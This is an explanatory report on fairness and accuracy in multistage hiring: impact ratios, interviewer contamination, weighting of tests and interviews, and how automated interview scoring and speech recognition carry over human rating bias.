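The advantage disappears if the test is much stricter than the interview, as the last two rows show. It also disappears if the two are equally strict and their scores do not correlate. De Corte and colleagues searched many other designs for general rules and found none.

All six ratios are far below 0.80, partly because the calculation uses an older estimate of 1.00 for the gap in test scores. Sackett and colleagues later reported a gap of 0.79, which would give somewhat higher ratios. De Corte and colleagues also varied the assumptions 10,000 times for eight designs with a personality measure as a third screen. The impact ratio of one design fell between about 0.20 and 0.51 in 90% of the runs, but designs that differed noticeably on average nearly always kept the same ranking. An employer can therefore use such a model to compare two designs, but the exact ratio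 it predicts is uncertain.

### Interviewers who know the test score

The calculations so far assume that the interviewer judges applicants only on the interview, but the test result is often in the applicant's file. An interviewer who sees a high score may take a vague answer as thoughtful, and one who sees a score just above the cut-off may look for signs of weakness.

Suppose an interviewer starts combining her own impression with the test score, giving the score half as much weight as her impression. If her ratings correlated 0.24 with test scores before, they now correlate about 0.61. The validity of her ratings rises from 0.42 to 0.47 because she is in effect calculating a composite score that includes useful information from the test. The Black–white gap in her ratings also rises, from 0.23 to about 0.51 if the gap in test scores is 0.79.

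Letting the test score influence an interviewer's rating may be acceptable if the employer treats that rating as the final decision, but it causes problems if the employer believes the score and the rating are independent. Adding them together would count the test twice, and the interviewer's agreement with the test would look like confirmation even though the score partly caused it. Her rating would also be less valid if she gave the score more weight than it deserves.

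There seems to be little direct evidence on how seeing test scores affects interviewers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Better Together* (2025) uses a design that could measure it. In one experiment, recruiters are randomly assigned to see or not see a report from an AI interview when drawing up a shortlist. The hiring managers who later interview the shortlisted applicants do not know which recruiters saw a report. An employer could do the same with test scores by hiding them from a random half of its interviewers. If it does not run such an experiment, it is safer to hide the scores from all interviewers until the interview ratings are final, and then combine the two scores with a fixed formula.

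### Impact ratios multiply

Two screens can each look acceptable while the process as a whole does not. Suppose a test and an interview each have a score gap of 0.23 standard deviations between two groups, their scores are uncorrelated, and half of the higher-scoring group passes each. Each screen then has an impact ratio of 0.82. Of 1,000 applicants from the higher-scoring group, 500 pass the first screen and 250 pass both. Of 1,000 from the other group, 409 pass the first and 167 pass both. The impact ratio of the whole process is 167 / 250, or 0.67, which is the product of the two screens' ratios.

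An employer that checked each screen separately against 0.80 could miss a combined impact ratio below that threshold. To keep the whole process at 0.80, two screens with equal ratios would each need about 0.89, and three would each need about 0.93. Whether the employer has a legal problem depends partly on whether the law applies to each step or to the final result.

Correlation between the scores softens the effect, because passing the first screen then narrows the gap between the groups on the second, as in the earlier example of an interview held after a test. With the same gaps and cut-offs, the ratios are:

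| Correlation between the two scores | Impact ratio of second screen, among those who reach it | Impact ratio of whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In every row, the overall ratio is 0.82 times the second screen's ratio. This multiplication is always correct if the second ratio counts only the people who reached that screen. It can give the wrong result if the employer takes the interview's ratio from a study of unscreened applicants, because using that ratio is correct only when test and interview scores are uncorrelated.

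In a more typical case, the gap between groups is 0.79 standard deviations on the test and 0.23 in the interview, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.24. The ratio of the groups' pass rates is then 0.43 for the test, 0.93 for the interview and 0.40 for the whole process, so someone who audited only the interview would find almost no disparity.

De Corte and colleagues give an example with three stages: a questionnaire about applicants' past experience, then an aptitude test combined with a personality measure, and finally a structured interview. The ratios of Black applicants' pass rates to white applicants' are 0.80, 0.43 and 0.93, which multiply to 0.32. For Asian applicants, the ratios are 0.86, 1.14 and 0.85. Their higher pass rate at the second stage partly offsets their lower rates at the other two, which leaves an overall ratio of 0.83.

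To calculate these ratios, an employer needs to know who entered and left each stage, and many employers don't know this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the seven-stage hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, and found that the agency did not record the make-up of the excluded pool. Adults aged 55 and over were absent from the process. Comparing pass rates at later stages could not have revealed their absence, because a group with no applicants has no pass rate.

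Correlation between the two screens can also partly undo an attempt to balance the shortlist by gender. In the data that Parasurama and Ipeirotis analysed, women made up 31% of applicants on average for jobs where they were in the minority. In a simulation, requiring every shortlist to be half female raised their share of finalists to 41%, but only to 36% in engineering and technical jobs. The simulated managers had no bias against women, but because fewer women applied, filling half the shortlist with women meant choosing some from further down the ranking. The shortlisted women therefore had lower average scores on the first screen than the shortlisted men. The more the managers looked for the same things as the first screen, the more of those women they rejected. If the two screens had been uncorrelated, half of the finalists would have been women.

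### When fair steps make an unfair process

Impact ratios count everyone, qualified or not. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, apply the same multiplication to qualified people only, following the idea of equality of opportunity. At each stage, they divide the pass rate of qualified minority applicants by that of qualified majority applicants:

ratio for the whole process = ratio at first stage × ratio at second stage

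If the ratios at the two stages are 1 + ε and 1 + δ, the guarantee for the whole process is (1 + ε)(1 + δ). A ratio of 1 at both stages therefore gives a ratio of 1 overall.

The proof is short but needs three assumptions. It assumes that the employer hires nobody who failed the first stage, and that the second ratio counts only qualified people who passed that stage. It also assumes that "qualified" means qualified for the job at both stages, even though the employer may be judging something else at the first.

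The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose a first screen passes everyone with a well-written CV and nobody else, so it makes no errors by its own standard. Among people who could do the job, 80% of the majority group but only 50% of the minority group have such a CV, because fewer minority applicants had help writing one. The interview then passes half of the qualified people who reach it from each group. As a result, 40% of qualified majority applicants and 25% of qualified minority applicants get the job, a ratio of 0.63. Each step is fair to the people who meet its standard, but the whole process is unfair to minority applicants who could do the job. An aptitude test raises the same problem if it measures reasoning accurately but reasoning is only part of the work.

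Bower and colleagues also ask whether it matters at which stage an employer corrects an imbalance. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the groups are equally qualified. If the employer gives minority applicants three times the majority applicants' chance of an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and on average hires 1.5 and 0.5. If it instead gives the preference at the hiring stage, it interviews 18 majority and 2 minority applicants, but the average hires are the same. If it gives the preference at the interview stage and managers then apply the opposite preference when hiring, the averages return to 1.8 and 0.2, the same as with no preference. A preference at the hiring stage cannot always make up for an imbalance in interviews, because if only one minority applicant gets an interview, the employer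 can hire at most one.

*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that a process which is fair at every stage is also fair overall, provided every stage uses the same standard. That standard can be either equal pass rates or equal chances for people who would turn out to be good. The result doesn't contradict the CV example, because the CV screen used a different standard from the rest of the process. The result also requires exact equality, and small shortfalls at each stage multiply just as impact ratios do.

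A process can be fair overall even if both stages are unfair, for example if the test has a ratio of 0.80 and the interview a ratio of 1.25. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) likewise shows that fair components can form an unfair system and that seemingly unfair ones can form a fair system. Requiring fairness at each stage can also lower the share of good candidates among those selected. In experiments with three standard datasets, Emelianov and colleagues found that this share was up to 1.6 times as high when only the final result had to be fair. But in some of those cases the intermediate stages were very unequal, and a fair final result would do little for the people rejected there.

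### Adapting the number of tests

Most employers give everyone the same screens in the same order. Cohen and colleagues show that it can be more efficient to decide after each result whether to hire, reject or test again. Their policy hires an applicant once the probability that she is skilled reaches a chosen level, rejects her if that probability falls below a new applicant's, and otherwise keeps testing her.

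If half of the applicants are skilled and the error rate is one in three, each pass doubles the odds that an applicant is skilled and each fail halves them. Requiring three passes out of three then means that 11% of hires are unskilled. An employer can get the same percentage by hiring applicants once their passes outnumber their fails by three and rejecting them once they have more fails than passes. Someone who passes twice, fails once and then passes twice more is hired, although she would have been rejected after that fail if three out of three were required.

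The adaptive policy rejects 47% of skilled applicants, while the fixed rule rejects 70%. It uses about 9.3 tests per hire, compared with 18 if everyone takes all three tests, or 10.7 if the employer stops testing people after their first failure. But it requires a supply of new tests whose errors are independent. A second interview with the same manager, or another version of a test that penalises slow readers, would not qualify.

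Requiring applicants to pass both screens still treats groups unequally if the screens are noisier for one of them. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, but each screen errs one time in four for group A and one time in three for group B. The employer then rejects 44% of skilled applicants from group A and 56% from group B, and accepts 6% of unskilled applicants from group A and 11% from group B. Cohen and colleagues prove that if both groups take the same number of tests and face the same threshold, the group with noisier tests has more false rejections and more false acceptances, wherever the threshold is set. Employers may then see that more of their hires from group B fail in the job and wrongly conclude that the group is less skilled.

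Adaptive testing keeps the share of unskilled hires below the same limit in both groups, but in this example it rejects 31% of skilled applicants in group A and 47% in group B. The employer can reduce the difference by rejecting group B applicants only when their fails outnumber their passes by two. It then rejects 23% of skilled applicants in group B, so group A has the higher rate of false rejections, and group B applicants take about 5.1 tests each on average instead of 2.8. To equalise the two rates exactly, the employer would have to apply the more lenient rule to only some members of group B.

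When scores are continuous, the number of tests each group needs is proportional to the variance of its errors, which is the square of the standard error. In the earlier example of statistical discrimination, scores have a reliability of 0.90 in one group and 0.60 in the other, so the second group would have to take six tests for every one that the first group takes. The employer could then estimate ability equally well in both groups, but few applicants would regard this as equal treatment.

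## Choosing weights and cut-offs when accuracy and equal pass rates conflict

An employer that wants capable hires and similar pass rates for different groups can change its screens in several ways, most of which have drawbacks for the employer or some applicants. The examples below compare Black and white applicants. They use Sackett and colleagues' average validities of 0.31 for the aptitude test and 0.42 for the structured interview, and average score gaps of 0.79 and 0.23. As before, test and interview scores correlate at 0.24.

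### Adjusting scores by group

The most direct way to equalise pass rates is to compare applicants only with members of their own group. The US Employment Service did this with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of 12 tests covering nine abilities, from vocabulary and arithmetic to finger dexterity. In 1981, with little publicity, it stopped reporting jobseekers' raw scores and began reporting their percentile within their own racial group. A Black jobseeker and a white jobseeker who were each at the 42nd percentile of their own group then had the same reported score, although the white jobseeker's raw score was higher. This became known as race-norming.

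It has the same effect as the equal-pass-rates rule in the earlier comparison of fairness definitions. Many more qualified people from the lower-scoring group pass, but an applicant from the higher-scoring group can fail with a higher score than someone from the lower-scoring group who passes. In that example, the two scores were 49 and 43.

A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the GATB in 1989. It found the test's measurement quality adequate and put its average validity at 0.25 to 0.35, lower than other researchers had reported. It also found that the test had too few alternative versions, so questions could leak, and that people could raise their scores on the timed parts by guessing at random on the last questions. The committee supported adjusting the scores because the test's errors kept out a larger share of capable minority workers than of capable white workers.

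The practice became widely known in 1990 and 1991 and caused public controversy. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 then banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American employers have since had to look for methods that apply the same rule to every applicant.

### A lower test cut-off

An employer with separate screens can let more people through the test and be stricter at the interview. In the next table, the employer always sets the interview cut-off so that 20% of white applicants get an offer. Performance is in standard deviations above the average white applicant.

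| White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Average performance of white hires | Impact ratio of whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 100% (no test) | 100% | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Interviewing 80% of white applicants instead of 50% raises the impact ratio considerably and hardly affects performance, because the employer relies more on the interview, which is the better predictor. The main drawback is that, with 800 white and 200 Black applicants, the number of interviews rises from about 440 to about 740. Some applicants also lose out, mainly those with good test scores who do only fairly well in the interview.

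Sackett and colleagues describe a very low test cut-off as a traditional remedy that sacrifices much of the performance gain from testing. That objection was fair when psychologists thought both screens had a validity of 0.51. At that validity, the same change would lower average performance from 0.83 to 0.77.

### Less weight on the test

An employer that uses a composite score can instead give the test less weight. The impact ratios below are again based on an assumed pass rate of 20% for white applicants.

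| Weight on test and interview | Validity | Black–white gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 38% and 62% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The most accurate weighting gives the test 38%. Equal weights are a poor choice here because giving the test 25% has the same validity and raises the impact ratio from 0.34 to 0.50. Below 25%, each further reduction in the test's weight lowers accuracy.

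The weights are meant for scores with the same spread. If test marks have a standard deviation of 15 and interview marks have one of 5, adding the raw marks gives the test three times the weight of the interview, which the employer may not have intended.

### Adding other predictors

Adding a measure with a small gap to a test with a large one reduces the overall gap, but by less than many people expect. In a composite with equal weights, the gap is:

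gap of composite = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √(2 + 2*r*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two gaps and *r* is the correlation between the scores. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, found that many of their colleagues expected the composite's gap to be the average of the two. If one measure has a gap of 1.00, the other has none and the two are uncorrelated, the average is 0.50, but the composite's gap is 0.71. Adding the scores keeps the full difference in points between the groups, but high and low results partly cancel within each group, so the spread less than doubles and the gap is larger than the average.

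For the same reason, two uncorrelated measures that each have a gap of 0.50 produce a composite with a gap of 0.71, larger than either. Each additional measure with no gap also reduces the composite's gap by less than the one before. Starting from a test with a gap of 1.00, adding one, two, three and four uncorrelated measures with no gap reduces it to 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, and reaching 0.45 requires every applicant to take five assessments.

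In *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007) cite a real example from 1996. A verbal ability test alone had a gap of 1.03. Adding a situational judgment test (which asks how applicants would handle situations at work), a structured interview and biodata reduced the gap to 0.63. Without the verbal test, the other three measures together had a gap of 0.23.

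### Treating close scores as equal

Score bands treat applicants as equal if random error could explain the difference between their scores. If each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.3. A common rule sets the width of the band at 1.96 times that figure, or about 12 points. If the best applicant scores 75, everyone who scores at least 63 is in the top band, which in this example includes about 10% of white applicants.

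The benefit depends on how the employer chooses within the band. Suppose it has enough places for 2% of white applicants:

| How the employer chooses | Average performance of white hires | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test scores | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| At random within the top band | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Best interviews within the top band | 1.06 | 0.18 |

Choosing at random within a band throws away useful information. A 12-point difference between two people may not be statistically significant, but on average the higher scorer performs about 0.37 standard deviations better. Choosing by interview works much better, though most of that gain comes from adding the interview, not from the band. Bands also have edges, so an applicant who scores 62 is in much the same position as one who just misses an ordinary cut-off.

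### More testing where scores are noisier

If scores contain more random error for one group, the employer can test that group more often and average the results. In the earlier example of statistical discrimination, a group B applicant with a true score of 65 had a 27% chance of failing a cut-off of 60. Averaging two tests lowers that chance to 19%, and averaging three lowers it to 14%. With six tests it is 7%, the same as for an equally able group A applicant who takes one test.

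The extra tests help the group's most able members, but they lower its overall pass rate from 22% to 17%, because fewer average applicants pass by luck. They also don't reduce a real difference in average scores. An employer that assigned the extra tests by race or sex would be treating the groups differently. Retesting everyone who scores near the cut-off avoids this problem and still helps the group with noisier scores more than the other group.

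### Pareto optimization

An employer with four or five predictors can combine the scores in countless ways, and its advisers used to try a few sets of weights and compare the results. De Corte and colleagues replaced this trial and error with Pareto optimization. A set of weights is Pareto-optimal if no other set improves either performance or the impact ratio without lowering the other. In the earlier table of test and interview weights, a 25% weight on the test is Pareto-optimal but a 50% weight is not.

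If all scores follow bell curves with the same spread in each group, formulas give the average performance and the impact ratio for any set of weights. The inputs are the share of applicants the employer will accept, the make-up of the applicant pool, and each predictor's validity, gap between groups and correlations with the other predictors.

A program first finds the weights that give the best performance regardless of pass rates, then the weights that give the highest impact ratio regardless of performance. On a graph of performance against impact ratio, these two results are the ends of the curve of best attainable combinations. The program draws a straight line between them, marks evenly spaced points along it, and moves outwards from each point at a right angle to the line until no set of weights can take it further. The points where it stops trace the rest of the curve.

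De Corte and colleagues calculated 21 points for an employer that hires 15% of its applicants, a quarter of whom are Black. With 1,000 applicants and 150 places, five of those points are:

| Average performance | Impact ratio | Black hires | Test | Interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 14 | 28% | 34% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 21 | 9% | 45% | 15% | 31% |
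| 0.66 | 0.65 | 27 | 0% | 54% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 32 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 34 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last four columns are the weights. Giving up 5% of the attainable performance raises the number of Black hires by about half. After that, each further improvement requires giving up more performance. The test's weight has fallen to zero by the time the impact ratio reaches 0.59, and raising the ratio to 0.80 requires relying mainly on a conscientiousness questionnaire, which predicts performance less well than the interview.

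The employer picks a point by deciding how much performance it is willing to give up, then reads off the weights. The method cannot determine whether giving up 1%, 5% or 10% is reasonable, because that depends on how much the employer values each goal. It can identify weights that do worse on one goal with no gain on the other. For example, among all weightings with an average performance of 0.66, the impact ratio ranges from 0.30 to 0.65.

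Sackett and colleagues advise choosing the weights before applicants take the tests, which may also be easier to defend in court. De Corte and colleagues argue that the method complies with the 1991 Act because everyone gets the same weights and cut-off. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (Rupp, Song and Strah, 2020) discusses where opponents might still challenge it.

### Why the curve may not hold

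The curve depends on estimates, so any errors in them distort the weights. If a predictor's gap happens to be unusually small in the employer's data, the program gives that predictor more weight, and the advantage partly disappears with the next group of applicants. Song, Wee and Newman (2017) simulated this effect in *Diversity shrinkage*. When a composite included an aptitude test and other kinds of measures, the loss of diversity was sizable in samples of 500 people or fewer. The loss was larger when the curve had predicted a larger improvement. For composites of reasoning tests only, it was usually negligible with at least 100 people. With samples of that size, the optimized weights still usually did better than equal weights.

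De Corte and colleagues varied every validity, gap and correlation by up to half in either direction to see whether the optimal weights would still beat weights that had originally been worse on both goals. The optimal weights remained better on both in 61% to 70% of comparisons and became worse on both in only 1% to 3%. So the method is fairly good at choosing between sets of weights, but the actual impact ratio may differ from the one it predicts.

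One year's results are also a poor check on the prediction. Sackett and colleagues give the example of 60 minority and 240 majority applicants competing for 30 jobs. Even if the groups have identical score distributions, the impact ratio falls below 0.80 about 24% of the time. With a gap of only 0.20, that happens about 53% of the time.

The 2007 method covers composite scores but not separate screens. In *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025) examine regression methods that penalise group differences while fitting the prediction formula. Rottman et al. (2023) study the same trade-off in video interviews scored by software in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*.

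### Dropping the test

The lower validity estimates have made aptitude tests easier to do without. Sackett and colleagues calculated the most accurate weights for six predictors, using both the older figures and their own:

| Predictor | Weight with old validities | Weight with new validities |
|---|---|---|
| Aptitude test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Structured interview | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Integrity test | 0.16 | 0.28 |
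| Biodata | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Situational judgment test | −0.09 | −0.13 |

The aptitude test falls from first place to fourth. Removing it would lower the composite's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. If half of the applicants are qualified and the employer accepts half, removing the test would lower the qualified share of those accepted from 73% to 65% with the old figures and from 71% to 69% with the new ones.

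The most accurate formula may not be usable because of its negative weights. An employer would have a hard time explaining to applicants why a better answer on the situational judgment test lowered their score. De Corte and colleagues' program lets the employer rule out such weights.

Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) examined the same six methods in more detail in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*. They conclude that leaving out aptitude tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 still lowers validity somewhat, though less than researchers used to think. The remaining conflict comes from the other methods, some of which also have sizable score gaps between groups.

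Few employers use six predictors. For an employer that uses only a test and an interview, dropping the test lowers overall validity from 0.47 to 0.42. If the test's own validity is 0.23, as newer data suggest, dropping it lowers overall validity only from 0.44 to 0.42.

### The case for keeping it

Dropping the test is much more attractive if the employer can afford to interview everyone. An employer with 10,000 applicants can't, so it would need another cheap screen, and the replacement may be worse. For example, the employer could require a minimum number of years of experience. In the averages from Sackett and colleagues, years of experience have a validity of only 0.07 and a Black–white gap of 0.49. Biodata predict performance better than the test, but developing a good questionnaire takes time and a large sample of employees.

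The test is also worth more for jobs with long and expensive training. Sackett and colleagues add that if good training and management after hiring bring most employees close to their best work, the employer may reasonably select for maximum performance, which favours the test. Critics of the new estimates, including Cucina and Hayes, think the test predicts more than supervisors' ratings show. If they are right, the loss from dropping it is larger than 0.05.

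*On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration* argues that the usual way of choosing weights undervalues diversity, because it predicts each person's performance separately and leaves out any benefit a more diverse team has for the group's performance. The case for that benefit is theoretical, so employers can't use it to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal pass rates.

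The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes simulations in which an algorithm was given only candidates' short-term scores, while researchers judged the hires by a separate measure of long-term quality. Quotas for minority candidates could improve long-term quality by offsetting bias in the short-term scores, but this depends on the scores underrating those candidates. Studies have generally not found that aptitude tests underrate Black employees, although the supervisors' ratings in those studies may themselves be biased.

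### Equal rates at every stage or only at the end

An employer with separate screens also has to decide where pass rates should be equal. Emelianov and colleagues call a process locally fair if it meets a fairness rule at every stage and globally fair if only the final selection has to meet it. They define the price of local fairness as:

price = share of good candidates under the global rule / share of good candidates under the local rule

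The global rule allows every selection that the local rule allows, and more, so the ratio of the best precision under the global rule to the best under the local rule is never below 1. The highest ratio in the paper's experiments was 1.6, which would result if, for example, 80% of those selected were good under the global rule and 50% under the local one. A fall from 80% to 50% is a 37.5% reduction in precision, not the 60% the paper reports.

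The global rule does better because the employer can use whatever information it has at the first stage to find good candidates, even if pass rates differ between groups, and correct the balance at the end. First-stage pass rates under the global rule differed by up to 60 percentage points.

The results also depended on when the program had data on candidates' group membership. When it had the data from the start, requiring equal pass rates at both stages usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but omitting that requirement led to larger gaps between groups' pass rates at the first stage. When it had the data only at the second stage, the first-stage gaps were smaller, but requiring equal pass rates reduced accuracy more. Emelianov and colleagues therefore suggest either hiding group membership at the first stage or requiring that stage to be fair.

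The researchers used records of incomes, criminal defendants and German loan applicants, not hiring data. They kept a few yes-or-no features and divided them artificially into two stages. They also assumed that the employer knows exactly how likely each type of candidate is to be good. The figure of 1.6 is evidence that the loss can be large, but it is not an estimate of what a typical employer would lose.

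American employers face a further restriction. The program could balance the groups by treating their members differently, but the law forbids separate cut-offs by race. With one cut-off for everyone and a gap of 0.79, an aptitude test gives equal pass rates only if everyone passes or no one does. Even if everyone passed the test, the impact ratio of the whole process would be only 0.71, as the earlier table of test cut-offs shows, because the interview has a gap too.

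## How automated scoring carries over the errors of tests and interviews

Interviewing every applicant is expensive mainly because people have to conduct or rate the interviews, and software that scores recorded answers removes most of that expense. Liff and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, calculate that an employer with 25,000 recorded interviews a year, each taking half an hour to rate, would save about 12,500 hours. Liff directs research at HireVue, which sells such software. The saving is worthwhile only if the scores are accurate, and a program trained on past interviews can learn the mistakes people made in them.

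Software that scores multiple-choice aptitude tests against an answer key adds few errors, but it doesn't change the tests' reliability or the score gaps between groups.

Interviews and most games have no simple answer key, so developers have usually scored them with machine learning, in which software finds the combination of words or other inputs that best predicts a known result, called the label. A newer method gives a large language model the applicant's answer and a scoring guide, or rubric, without training the model on the employer's past applicants.

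### Learning from raters

The label is most often a human rating. Liff and colleagues built models for 15 competencies, such as adaptability and composure, from recordings of real US applicants. Thirty trained raters scored the answers on five-point scales with written examples, and at least two of them rated each answer. The raters saw one answer per applicant at a time, so a strong first answer could not raise the marks for later ones.

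The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.66, and the models' scores also correlated 0.66 with them on answers held back from training. The models therefore agreed with the ratings roughly as well as a second panel of such raters would. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reports a similar pattern across the research, with correlations of about 0.60 both between software and raters and between raters.

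A model can match a panel despite noisy ratings because random errors largely cancel over many examples. Hickman, Liff and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought* that, for most qualities, validity and reliability rose little beyond 500 training examples.

Noisy labels make a model hard to check. For *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 people applying for a fictional management traineeship. The ratings of their interview performance had a reliability of only 0.38 to 0.58. At 0.38, even a model that captured the raters' shared judgement perfectly would correlate only about 0.62 with their ratings.

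Errors that the raters share do not cancel. Suppose two groups answer equally well, but raters mark group B down by 0.30 standard deviations because of how its members phrase things. The developers leave group membership out of the data, but the words partly reveal it. In a simple linear model:

gap in predicted ratings = raters' penalty × share of the variation in group membership that the words explain

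If the predictions correlate 0.66 with the ratings, the results are:

| Source of scores | Gap in rating units | Standardized gap | Impact ratio if half of group A passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Model, words explain none of group membership | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model, words explain 40% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Model, words explain all | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the standardized gap is larger for the model than for the raters. The model leaves out the unpredictable part of the ratings, so its scores vary less and the same penalty moves more people below the cut-off.

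A model lacks a rater's changing moods, but it can apply a learned penalty to every applicant. Campion, by contrast, writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias", and notes that none of the main studies found that machine scoring increased adverse impact. That finding is reassuring about the systems studied, but it does not show that the ratings themselves were fair.

Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) compared automated and human assessments of video interviews in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring*. They found systematic differences between graders, and a model could account for some of these if developers measured them when training it. That would not correct a prejudice all the graders shared, because comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

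### Learning from past hires

Training a scoring model on job performance avoids relying on interview raters, but employers have performance records only for the people they hired. Suppose an employer hires the 20% of applicants with the highest sum of test and interview scores. If the test and interview have their average validities of 0.31 and 0.42, and their scores correlate at 0.24, the test's correlation with performance among those hired is only about 0.04. Applicants with low test scores are hired only if they interview very well, and because interview scores also predict performance, they perform about as well on average as hires with high test scores.

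A vendor that then trained a reasoning game on these employees would find that reasoning hardly matters. Ordinary regression could still recover the right weights if the training data included every score the employer had used for selection, but hiring managers also act on impressions that nobody records.

Other systems learn from past decisions, such as who got an interview. These labels exist for rejected applicants too, but they mark every wrongly rejected applicant as unsuitable. Zhao and Wei explain that records from recruitment platforms also mix up exposure, preference and qualification. A recruiter may have ignored a good candidate only because she appeared far down the search results.

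Past decisions can still be useful labels if people made them carefully. Campion, Campion and colleagues analysed text from applications to the US Air Force's Officer Training School, in four samples totalling 1,828 people, to predict who would be selected. Campion's review reports that scoring the text both improved the prediction of job performance and reduced adverse impact.

Developers can also use test results as labels. *Better job application systems* (2025) describes a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews, using validated labels instead of interviewers' opinions. This removes the interviewers' prejudice from the labels, but the model may reproduce the test's large group gaps. Such a model would also add little for an employer that already uses an aptitude test, because it would estimate the same ability less accurately.

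### Words, voices, faces and games

Most of the useful information in a recorded interview seems to be in the words. In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models to estimate cognitive ability from mock interviews. Words predicted it best, and neither tone of voice nor facial and body movement added anything, so Hickman et al. suggest using only words for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that models using text, sound and images estimated personality only modestly better than models using text alone.

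Extra inputs can also make a scorer less fair. In a 2021 case study of mock interviews, Brandon Booth and colleagues found that adding voice and facial features to a scorer based on words barely improved accuracy but increased bias. Liff and colleagues left out both kinds of features, partly because of legal concerns and evidence that image-based data can be less accurate for some groups.

Word choice can also reveal an applicant's age, gender, race and education. Deleting the most obvious clues helps only partly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a program that neutralises protected characteristics and their close proxies, then recalculates each decision. Correcting the decisions it flagged raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because supposedly merit-based features still carried information about group membership.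 The data came from a US census and a criminal justice system, so the size of the effect may differ in hiring.

Games supply other inputs, such as reaction times and the number of attempts. A hand tremor may slow an applicant's responses without affecting their reasoning. If the training data included few disabled people, the model has little chance to learn that slow responses can have different causes.

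### Speech recognition, accents and deaf applicants

Most automated interview scorers work from a transcript, so speech recognition errors occur before any scoring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, by hand and with four speech recognition systems. They then trained scoring models on each version and compared the results.

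The commercial systems showed significant bias in nearly every comparison between native and non-native English speakers, white interviewees and people of colour, and men and women. But this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. The score gaps between groups hardly changed, and the scores matched human ratings about equally well in each group. One likely reason is that the scoring models add up many small clues, so a few wrong words make little difference.

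The result is reassuring for average applicants in the groups studied, but less so for someone whose speech the software barely recognises, because a transcript with half the words wrong contains little to score. *AVI-Personality* excluded 51 of 793 recruits because of corrupted audio, even though every participant was a native English speaker. An employer that did the same would reject people because of a technical fault.

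Allison Koenecke, a speech recognition researcher, said in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that such data can determine whether an applicant gets another interview or the job. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, replied that the company's assessments help ensure employers evaluate candidates only on job-related skills.

Regulators have received two complaints about these issues. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting firm that sells hiring assessments. The ACLU alleged that Aon marketed its products as free of bias even though they could disadvantage people because of their race or disability.

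In 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with state and federal civil rights agencies. They filed it for a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit, and alleged that Intuit had refused her request for human captioning in a video interview. HireVue denied the claims and said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring for that interview. Both complaints contain allegations, not findings by an agency or court.

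Speech recognition can also get the question wrong. A deaf applicant may need captions to understand a spoken question. Wrong captions can lead her to answer a different question, and even a perfect scorer would then give her a low mark.

### How trained interview scorers perform

Liff and colleagues provide the fullest published figures for a commercial product. They compared scores for 181,745 pairs of answers from people interviewed twice on the same competency, six weeks apart on average, and found a correlation of 0.72. Earlier research on human-scored interviews held a year apart found correlations of 0.26 to 0.30, but the longer interval probably explains part of the difference.

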